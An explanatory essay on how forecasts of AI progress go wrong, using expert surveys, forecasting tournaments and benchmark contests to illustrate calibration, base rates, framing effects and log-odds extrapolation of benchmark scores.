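# Systematic errors in forecasts of AI progress, and how simple questions reveal them

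## What an AI forecast is, and when a miss counts as an error

An AI forecast is a claim, made before anyone knows the outcome, about what AI systems will do or what their use will lead to. In a survey of late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

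The score was clearly a surprise, but it is harder to say whether the experts had made a mistake. According to a note under the Institute's post, the set held only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. The four best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Each additional solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points.

AI forecasters have often been surprised in this way, and people who study the record disagree about what it shows. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that the general public and superforecasters (people who were highly accurate on earlier, mostly geopolitical, questions) expected far too little progress. Domain experts, whom organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject and not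 for a forecasting record, did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly too much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI systems can do in real research work. Both may be right, since they address different questions.

### Three forms of question

Forecasters answer a yes-or-no question with a probability. The website AI Digest asked 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median answer was 60% and that OpenAI did raise the rating.

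Other questions ask for a number, often a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. The best score published by a given date is the state of the art. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a related measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in April and May 2026 for the longest time horizon at 80% success that any system would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

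The Institute also asked the same people when a system would reach 80% success on tasks of eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. An expert who answers 2030 to this question thinks there is an even chance that it will happen by then and an even chance that it will take longer.

A forecast in one form can be converted into another. In a 2022 tournament, participants forecast the year in which an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Their answers also give a probability for any particular year. Number and date questions can also be checked against each other. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the time horizon must double about every seven months. To then reach eight hours during 2030, it needs to double only once every two and a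 half years, or less often. The median expert may be a different person on each question, but the group seems either to have expected a sharp slowdown or not to have compared its two answers.

### Where the forecasts come from

The longest series of researcher surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods says that its lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest round, her team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed answers from 1,580 respondents. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the response rate as 10%. It also reports two cautions from the survey team. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less, and the answers were more than 18 months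 old when the results came out.

Forecasting platforms are open to anyone. On Metaculus, the best known of them, users answer questions on many subjects and gain or lose points based on how they did against other users. The site's own forecast gives more weight to people who have been right before, as Alexander explains in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

Tournaments run for a fixed period on a fixed list of questions, sometimes for money. *AI forecasting one year in* describes a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. Organisers of such contests typically pay by a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*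 reports that the broader 2022 tournament, which included the Olympiad question, had 169 domain experts and superforecasters and 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Of those questions, 38 have answers so far.

The Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks much the same people new questions every month. The LiveCodeBench Pro and time-horizon forecasts both come from this panel. Researchers can also repeat a question to see who has changed their mind, which they cannot do in a survey with mostly new respondents. AI systems have recently become another source of forecasts, and in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Institute rates the best of them about level with superforecasters on its own test.

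### The working vocabulary

Suppose someone asks whether the best score on a new benchmark will double within a year. A forecaster looks up 20 earlier benchmarks and finds that the best score doubled within a year on 8 of them. Those 20 benchmarks are her reference class, the set of past cases she uses for comparison. Her base rate, how often the event happened in those cases, is 40%. If she looks only at the five mathematics benchmarks among them, and the score doubled on four, her base rate is 80%, so she has to choose the reference class carefully.

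A forecaster may instead give a range. If her 90% interval for next June's best score runs from 20% to 45%, she believes there is a 90% chance that the score will fall inside it. She normally puts a 5% chance on a score below 20% and a 5% chance on one above 45%. We can compare her forecast with one from a naive rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. If she gives each of 20 events a 70% chance, about 14 should happen, and if she gives 90% intervals for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Someone who says "30%" every morning in a place where it rains on 30% of days is calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

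The resolution of a question is the ruling on what its answer turned out to be, and different rulings can change whether a forecast was too high or too low. For example, the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, and the Forecasting Research Institute treats GPT-5.2's 33% as the lowest value its question can resolve to. Todd gives 53% as the score by the end of 2025. A forecast of 40% for that date would be too high by the first figure and too low by the second.

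An aggregate forecast combines many people's forecasts into one. If five people answer 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 80%, the median is 20% and the average is 31%. Most of the figures that newspapers attribute to "experts" are medians, which don't show how much individual forecasts differ. For example, a quarter of the superforecasters on the Institute's panel expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Some forecasters may therefore be right even when the median is wrong.

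### What a miss can show

Events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. If she gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events, there is a 65% chance that at least one happens. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave a probability of 8.6% to the Olympiad gold that AI systems reached in July 2025, and superforecasters gave 2.3%. Events with a probability of 8.6% happen about one time in twelve, so the medal alone does not prove the experts wrong, but it is still evidence against their view. Someone who had said 40% would have given the outcome almost five times the probability that the experts did, so the medal raises the odds of her view of AI relative to theirs by that factor.

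Repeated misses are stronger evidence of error than a single miss. If a forecaster gives 20 events a 10% chance each and those probabilities are right, two events should happen on average, and the chance of six or more is about 1%. The 1% figure assumes that the events are independent, which is seldom true of AI benchmarks. A better training method can raise scores on several at once, so six misses may come from a single surprise. People also repeat the forecasts that failed badly and forget the dull ones that came true, so a collection of striking misses is weak evidence of error unless we know how many forecasts it came from.

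With enough forecasts, one can begin to tell whether misses come from bad luck, intervals that are too narrow, a bias in one direction, or a belief that was already false when the forecaster stated it.

Misses should be attributed to bad luck when they happen about as often as the forecaster said they would, and when the forecasts are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Timing is one source of bad luck. In the benchmark contest, the record score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, came out on the day the question resolved.

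If results keep landing outside a forecaster's 90% intervals more than one time in ten, and on both sides, the intervals are too narrow. The forecaster is overconfident, though their central estimates may be fine. Sometimes intervals are too narrow because the forecasting website limits their width, as the benchmark contest's website did on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, later estimated a 40% chance that without the limit his interval would have contained the result for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

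Todd's forecasts show how little we can conclude from a short record. By October 2026, three of his panel forecasts were inside his intervals and two had missed, both because he expected too little. If those were 90% intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time, so the result would be suspicious but not conclusive. If they were 50% intervals, two misses would be about what we should expect. Todd's account does not give the confidence level, so the count means very little.

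If a forecaster has no bias in one direction, about half of the results over many questions should fall above their median forecasts and half below. A bias need not extend to every subject. The tournament participants who underestimated AI progress were not simply pessimistic about technology, because they overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and domain experts' was $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50.

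Comparing how many milestones arrived early and how many arrived late can mislead if the forecast dates haven't passed yet. Alexander counted nine milestones from the 2022 researcher survey that came sooner than the median forecast and none that came later. But he was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date on the list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late yet. His finding that eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals is more informative, though some of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered.

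That last fault is different because it is a mistake about the present. Respondents who gave 2027 as the date for a standard of poker that a program had reached in 2019 were already wrong when they answered. A milder version is starting from an out-of-date figure. Epoch AI found that some people in the AI Digest survey based their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, on a best score of 55% when OpenAI's o3 had already reached 71.7%. They probably took the old figure from the survey itself, where the reference numbers were updated some weeks after release. The median forecast was still too high, at 88% against a result of 80.9%, so a low starting point does not guarantee a low forecast.

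### Why ordinary questions make better tests

Forecasts of human-level AI attract the most attention, but they are nearly useless for finding out who forecasts well. One reason is that they can take decades to check. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If they do, the median estimate for the year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2065. Nobody can check such a forecast in time to improve the next one. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out that feedback on forecasts of catastrophe is also slow, and that good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

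Even someone willing to wait for the outcome would have to decide which answer to grade. In the latest researcher survey, the 50% date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, though differences in definition and wording may account for part of it. Alexander reports that the two dates in 2016 were 2061 and 2138. He suspects that many respondents had never thought the matter through and made up an answer on the spot, in which case small changes in wording could move their answers by decades.

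People disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian site Playtech. Another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small, but everyone in it had the same definition and could look at the same systems. These researchers could therefore disagree about whether a forecast of "AGI by 2026" was correct.

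Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people with confident opinions about AI tend to state them in a form that can't be refuted, such as "AIs can never reason", rather than a testable one, such as "an AI system will never beat a human at Go". His remedy was a list of about 30 questions, half yes-or-no and half asking for a 90% range, with a yearly email to remind people of their answers. Questions about a benchmark score or a company's revenue at the end of next year work well because the answer comes within months, both sides can agree beforehand on where to look it up, and a forecaster who misses will find it hard to say afterwards that she meant something else.

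Forecasters who score well on such questions will not necessarily be right about the large ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risks, so the early questions gave little help in deciding whose long-run views to trust. Choosing questions because they are easy to mark is also risky. Naam points out that benchmarks favour tasks that a machine can mark as passed or failed, and that real work is messier. A forecaster could predict benchmark scores very well and still be badly wrong about what AI systems do in an office. A fair test therefore needs some questions about use, such as how much customers pay for AI or the length of the tasks it completes on the job, even though these are harder to resolve.

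## Questions that reveal an error before the future arrives

Some forecasting errors can be found as soon as people answer, without waiting for the outcome, because their answers conflict with each other or with something that has already happened. Four checks can find these errors using little more than a list of answers and some arithmetic.

Much of the evidence comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. In each round, Katja Grace's team asked researchers when AI would be able to do tasks such as folding laundry or writing a school history essay. AI Impacts describes the questions as almost identical from round to round, so we can compare answers across years.

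### Ask about something already done

A researcher can add an achievement with a known date to a list of things that AI has not yet done, and ask forecasters when each will happen. Anyone who gives a future date for that achievement is wrong about what AI has already done.

Grace's team ran this test unintentionally in 2022. To compare the answers with those from 2016, they kept all 32 original milestones, including several that AI systems had reached since then. One was to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten human players at Texas hold 'em, including a World Series champion. Alexander reports that all three judges who graded the milestones counted this one as met. The median respondent in 2022 expected it to be met in 2027. The judges dated two other milestones, sorting unfamiliar objects into classes and writing Python code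 for a standard sorting algorithm, to 2021. The median respondent expected both in 2025.

The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that the poker milestone would be reached in 2019, which was exactly right. So people asked three years before the event dated it better than people asked three years after it. The two groups were similar. Both were made up of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the response rates were 21% in 2016 and 17% in 2022. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016.

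One objection is that this is a trick question, because asking when AI will reach a standard implies that it hasn't yet. Respondents who remembered Pluribus might have thought the question meant something harder, such as entering the real tournament and winning it. A few respondents did answer "zero years", but others may not have felt confident enough to reject the question's premise.

Alexander's reply is that ChatGPT provides a control group. It came out three months after the survey ended, and the judges ruled that it met five more milestones. All five were still open when the researchers answered, so there was no trick, and the right answer was about three months. The median answers were:

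- five years for sorting lists of numbers much longer than any in training
- four years for answering factual questions that a web search would settle
- five years for answering open-ended factual questions
- ten years for giving good answers to questions that have no definite answer
- nine years for explaining an AI's choice of moves in a computer game

If confusion about the old milestones had caused the errors, respondents should have done better on these five. They did no better.

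This is convincing evidence about the group's forecasts, but weaker evidence about what its members knew. All five rulings depend on one product, so they amount to a single surprise. Failing to foresee a product launch is also a different error from not having heard of a famous poker match. Organisers could tell the two errors apart by offering "already done" as an answer and asking anyone who chooses it to name the system.

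Even a clear failure on this test supports only a narrow conclusion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains that each respondent in the 2023 round answered questions about only four of 39 tasks, so a specialist in computer vision could easily be asked about games. A wrong answer would show that she doesn't follow that field, but she may still be a good judge of progress in her own. Forecasters can avoid this error by checking whether the milestone has already been reached, and what the best result is so far, before naming a date.

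### Ask the same thing twice

If someone has a settled view, rewording a question slightly shouldn't change their answer much. You can test this by giving two versions of a question to the same person, or one version to each of two random parts of a group, and comparing the answers.

Each round of the survey includes such a pair of questions. One is when machines will outdo people at every task ("high-level machine intelligence"), and the other is when they will outdo people at every occupation ("full automation of labour"). Both are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone deploys them.

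Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Respondents have put it decades later every time. These are the years by which each group as a whole gave a 50% chance:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
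| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, puts full automation 122 years ahead, in 2138. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and Portfolio gives those for the latest round, which the team published in September 2026. The gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation has narrowed since 2022, but it is still longer than most careers. The gap is much smaller between the dates given a 10% chance. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance to high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and to full automation by 2037.

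Grace and colleagues mention several possible explanations that would make the gap less serious. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or disasters. Some respondents may have thought that occupations include physical work and tasks do not. Some may have estimated when employers will adopt the machines. These readings would explain the answers but not fully excuse them, because the wording includes "every task" and an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

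The order of the questions may matter too. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, most often in computing and mathematics, which is close to their own work. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

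The gap is in the group's answers and doesn't prove that any one person holds both views, because 1,714 people answered about tasks and only 774 about occupations.

Grace's team also asked for answers in two forms. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave a number of years for each. The other half received three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. Both forms describe the same rising curve of probability over time, so both should give the same 50% date.

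Survey respondents' forecasts depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. In 2016, respondents asked when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images said 2020. Those asked for the probability by 2026 also said 50%. Together, these answers imply no chance that the milestone arrives between 2020 and 2026, which surely no one believed. In 2023, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for people who gave years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in the earlier rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The 2047 date that newspapers quoted therefore combines the answers of one half of the sample, which said about 2040, and the other half, which said about 2057.

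The team also has to turn thousands of answers into one date. It fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, averages the curves, and takes the year in which the average reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Small changes to the code and data cleaning moved the 2022 survey's date from 2059 to 2060, so a one-year difference between rounds isn't meaningful.

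Comparisons over time are safer, provided the wording and method stay the same. In 2023, even the later of the two answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years from 2022. Researchers really had come to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, though we can't say exactly when they expected it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly lists framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys and repeated questions among their strengths.

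A forecaster can run this test alone. If she gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and, a week later, a 40% chance of arriving by 2040, at least one number is wrong unless she has learned something in between. The test doesn't show which one, and two answers that agree may both be wrong.

### Ask a crowd for ranges

When many people give a 90% interval for the same quantity, each interval can look sensible even if they overlap too little for 90% of them to be right. Researchers can check this by finding the value that lies inside the most intervals. The share of intervals that contain this value is the largest share that can turn out to be right.

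In a list of forecasting questions about AI, Carlini asked people what percentage of the other participants in a widely recognised programming contest the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat. Anyone with no idea could have given a range of 0% to 100%, which is certain to contain the answer. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that people gave such narrow ranges that at most half of them can be right, whatever the answer turns out to be.

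Suppose five people give these ranges: 10–30%, 20–45%, 40–60%, 55–80% and 75–95%. No result falls inside more than two of them, so at least three of the five people will be wrong, although each claims only a 10% chance of being wrong. The ranges are 22 points wide on average, so even if they overlapped more, they would leave most of the scale uncovered.

The result on a single question like this could still be bad luck. If every interval has a 10% chance of missing the answer, the share of people who miss must average 10% over many questions. The share can reach 50% on at most one question in five, because that alone brings the average to 10%. But Carlini found the same overconfidence across all his questions, which luck doesn't explain well.

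We can't tell from the ranges alone who is wrong. The person who says 75–95% may be overconfident or may know more than the others. By the time Carlini wrote, OpenAI had announced results for its o3 model that he thought would probably beat 90% or more of human participants, so within months the low ranges looked likely to be wrong. Some of the scatter may also come from people having different contests in mind, which would be partly due to how the question was worded.

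People can also pass this test and still be overconfident. If all five had said 40–60%, their ranges would match, but a result of 80% would fall outside all of them.

Ranges are not always as bad as those on Carlini's site. In the AI Digest survey, people could add an 80% interval to each forecast for the end of 2025, and between 111 and 149 people gave a valid one on each question. Epoch AI reports that the share of these intervals containing the result ranged from 70% to 87% across the five benchmarks and averaged 81%, very close to the intended 80%. For company revenue, the share was only 58%. These forecasters were predicting about one year ahead and could see the current scores. The interval was also optional, so the people who gave one may have been more careful than the rest.

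### Look for values that cannot occur

Many quantities have a floor or a ceiling. The check is to work out these limits first and then look for forecasts outside them.

The AI Digest survey included a question on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 matches the standard that human experts set. Scores can go above 1 because an AI system can beat the experts, but they have a limit, which is easy to forget. The highest possible scores on the seven problems are about 1.36, 2.53, 1.25, 1.81, 2.51, 1.80 and 1.48. A system's overall score is the average over the problems, so it can't exceed 12.74 divided by 7, or about 1.82.

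Some people forecast more than the ceiling. After reading people's explanations, Epoch AI suspects that they never considered the ceiling, though they may have thought it was wrong, since it is an estimate. They only had to average seven numbers based on the survey's background notes to calculate it.

The score used to resolve the question covered only five of the seven problems. The highest possible average ranges from 1.54 to 2.03 depending on which five are counted, so a forecast of 1.9 could be achievable with some sets of five but not others.

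The best published score on a benchmark can't go down unless someone withdraws a result or changes the test, so the current record is also a floor for forecasts of the state of the art. A forecast of 65% on SWE-bench Verified would have looked like modest progress to the people who started from the out-of-date record, but it was already impossible because it was below the true record.

This check catches only gross errors, since a forecast inside the limits may still be poor. On RE-Bench, some forecasters gave impossible answers, but the group still did very well, with a median forecast of 1.1 against a result of 1.13.

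### Watch for dates that keep their distance

The four checks don't explain why the 2022 respondents did so badly when the 2016 respondents had done so well. Of the milestones that Alexander could grade from the 2016 survey, six came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue. Only one result, on the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the 90% intervals. The 2022 respondents predicted dates that were too late for all nine milestones that had arrived, and the order they predicted had almost no correlation with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). They expected beating the best human players at Angry Birds to come first, but AI still hadn't done it when Alexander wrote in 2023.

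Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's law, named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that people always predict transformative AI about 30 years from when they make the forecast. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting but too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it. Alexander suspects that something similar happens with smaller milestones. People may have a stock number of years that they give for anything "hard but not impossible", regardless of when they make the forecast.

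In 2016, for example, the median respondent expected AI to be able to sort long lists of numbers in five years, in 2021. In 2022 the median forecast was again five years away, in 2027. The judges dated the milestone to 2022, so the first forecast was one year too early and the second was five years too late.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Judges' date (as of 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at World Series poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
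| Sort very long lists | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple Python algorithms | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021.5 | 2027 | not yet |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | not yet |

Across the 32 milestones, Alexander found that the predicted dates slipped by a median of three years between the surveys. That is about halfway between zero, the slip if people had kept to the same dates, and six, the slip if they had kept predicting each milestone the same number of years away. The average slip was about one year because three dates moved much earlier, including the date for proving theorems, which moved by 29 years.

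The medians also show that respondents favor round numbers. In Alexander's tables, 15 of the 32 medians from 2016 fall in 2026, exactly ten years ahead, and 16 of the 32 from 2022 fall in 2027, exactly five years ahead. Eight milestones moved from 2026 to 2027. Respondents in 2022 may have rounded four years up to five. If so, these shifts provide little evidence about Platt's law.

A forecast that stays the same number of years away can also be reasonable. Suppose that a breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it will have arrived always passes 50% between six and seven years from now, so someone who says "seven years" in 2016 and again in 2022 hasn't made a mistake. Repeating the forecast is an error only if the work has advanced in the meantime. Work on language tasks had clearly advanced by 2022, since OpenAI had released GPT-2,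 a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, in 2019.

Platt's law doesn't fit the large questions well either. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed, so it came closer as the years passed, while the date for full automation moved 26 years later. In the 2023 survey, the law stopped fitting the task forecasts as well. If respondents had kept the tasks the same number of years away, the dates would have moved one year later. The dates for 11 of the 32 tasks did move later, but on average the dates moved one year earlier. That survey took place after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many researchers seem to have changed their minds.

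### How firm the milestone grades are

Alexander calls the grading hard and subjective, and his own tables disagree on two milestones. The table for the 2016 survey says AI systems built a 3D model from a video in 2021 and transcribed accented speech as well as a person in 2022. The table for the 2022 survey lists both as not yet achieved. If neither has been achieved, the 2016 group has four early milestones instead of six, and if both have, the 2022 group has eleven instead of nine. The contrast between the surveys holds either way, but the 2016 group is evenly split, with six early and six late, only if both milestones count as achieved.

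The survey's definition of "feasible" makes it easier to prove that a forecast was too late than that it was too early. In 2023 a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded labs "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't show that it isn't, because the labs may not have tried. Beating people at Angry Birds may be an example. Some of the overdue milestones from 2016 may therefore not be real forecasting errors. The poker result is more reliable because it depends on a public match and a unanimous ruling.

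Alexander's grades stop in 2023, and the status of several milestones has changed since. The median forecast for AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051 in the first survey and 2027 in the second. The Olympiad gold came in a different contest, so it doesn't prove that AI has reached this milestone, but it makes 2051 look far too late. The 2023 respondents also gave at least an even chance that by 2028 an AI system would download and fine-tune a language model on its own. One of the RE-Bench problems is to fine-tune GPT-2, and by the end of 2025 the best system's average score was above the human standard. This is strong evidence that the milestone has been met, but not proof, because an average can hide a failure on one problem.

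The largest change is in mathematics. In 2023, respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top journal and 27 years to solve long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. By 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI (October 2026) published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If even a few of the manuscripts would pass review at a top journal, AI reached the first milestone almost two decades earlier than respondents expected in 2023.

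The hardest test of the 2016 survey's forecasts is also coming at the end of this year, when judges can assess the 15 milestones with a median date of 2026. By the time Alexander wrote, the judges had credited six of them as achieved. The other nine include assembling any Lego set, beating the best human runners over five kilometres and composing a song good enough for the US Top 40. If the judges find that most of these nine are still out of reach, the 2016 respondents were too optimistic about those tasks, and their record will look less impressive than it did in 2023.

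## Choosing a base rate for a benchmark score

A forecaster who finds a contradiction in her answers still has to decide what to forecast instead. To predict next year's best score on a benchmark, she needs a rate of progress, which she can take from that benchmark's history or from the history of other benchmarks. This choice mattered a lot in the 2021 contest on four benchmarks.

Most of the evidence concerns MATH, a set of competition problems that is now too easy to separate the leading systems. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus users to forecast the best score by January 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. On *MathNet* (2026), a newer set of Olympiad-level problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% in April 2026. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad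 that July.

### The Hypermind contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at UC Berkeley and one of the creators of MATH, commissioned the contest in August 2021 from the forecasting platform Hypermind. Entries stayed open until the end of September. Forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025:

- MATH has 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and a system must produce the exact answer.
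- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level.
- Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognises what happens in a video clip.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still classify small pictures after someone has altered them to fool it.

Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes to cover all four years, and 60 to 70 people took part. That comes to about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 per forecast. The 2022 round paid less than that, because prizes were larger for forecasts further ahead.

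| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

Two of the four results, those for MATH and MMLU, fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the intervals were well calibrated and the questions independent, two or more misses would happen about 5% of the time. The questions weren't independent, but the size of the MATH miss is hard to explain by bad luck. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% on MATH.

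The crowd did expect MATH scores to rise a long way eventually, forecasting 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. The 2025 forecast startled Steinhardt when he first saw it, and he wasn't sure that even the top of his own range would have included 50%. The best score reached 50% three years before the crowd expected.

Two other forecasts count against the explanation that the forecasters didn't try very hard because so little money was at stake. Eli Lifland, who published his reasoning, expected slower progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He later estimated a 90% chance that the MATH result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even if the website hadn't limited the width of his forecast. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on width. The group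 gave only about a 25% chance to a score above 50.3% by 2026, and the record reached that figure four years early. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so the two forecasts may not be independent, but neither low pay nor a width limit can explain the second one.

### Rates from the benchmark's own history

The simplest naive rule is to predict no change. For MATH in June 2022, that gives 6.9%, the record when the contest opened. The rule did badly that year, but any forecast should put some probability on no change, because a year can pass without anyone publishing a better result.

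Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, estimated that probability for the following year. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set broad new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He guessed that major papers on mathematics arrive at 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. If the two were independent, the chance of neither would be 6%. He raised it to 12% because the two are probably correlated and because the makers of a new model might not test it on MATH.

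Another rule is to extend a straight line through past scores in percentage points. In July 2022, Steinhardt calculated that the MATH record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would take it from 50.3% to 85.1% by June 2023. He seems to have divided the rise by 15 months, but it took nearly 16, which gives a forecast of 83%. The larger problem is that at 2.9 points a month, the line passes 100% before the end of 2023.

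The line also depends on which results the forecaster draws it through. Steinhardt listed three stretches of progress on MMLU:

- 7.5 points in 3 months, or 2.5 a month
- 11.1 points in 14 months, or 0.8 a month
- 16.1 points in 17 months, or 0.9 a month

These rates put a score of 67.5% at between 77% and 97.5% a year later. He settled on 1.2 points a month by judgement.

A line in log-odds can't go above 100%. The odds of a score are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a score p, written as a fraction:

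L = ln(p / (1 − p))

and to get back from log-odds to a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Doubling a low score adds about 0.7, and so does halving the share of errors when the score is high. Going from 5% to 10% therefore counts as the same amount of progress as going from 90% to 95%. Log-odds suit benchmarks with a few easy problems, a few very hard ones and many in between, because steady improvement raises scores on them slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

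The MATH record of 6.9% has log-odds of −2.60. The crowd forecast 12.7%, or −1.93 in log-odds, which is a gain of 0.67 and a little less than double the record score. The result was 50.3%, or 0.01 in log-odds. That is a gain of 2.61, almost four times the gain the crowd expected. The crowd's forecasts for the next three years imply further gains of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.88, so its forecasts form roughly a straight line in log-odds, whether or not anyone was thinking on that scale. It was reasonable to forecast a roughly straight line, but the crowd made the slope far too shallow.

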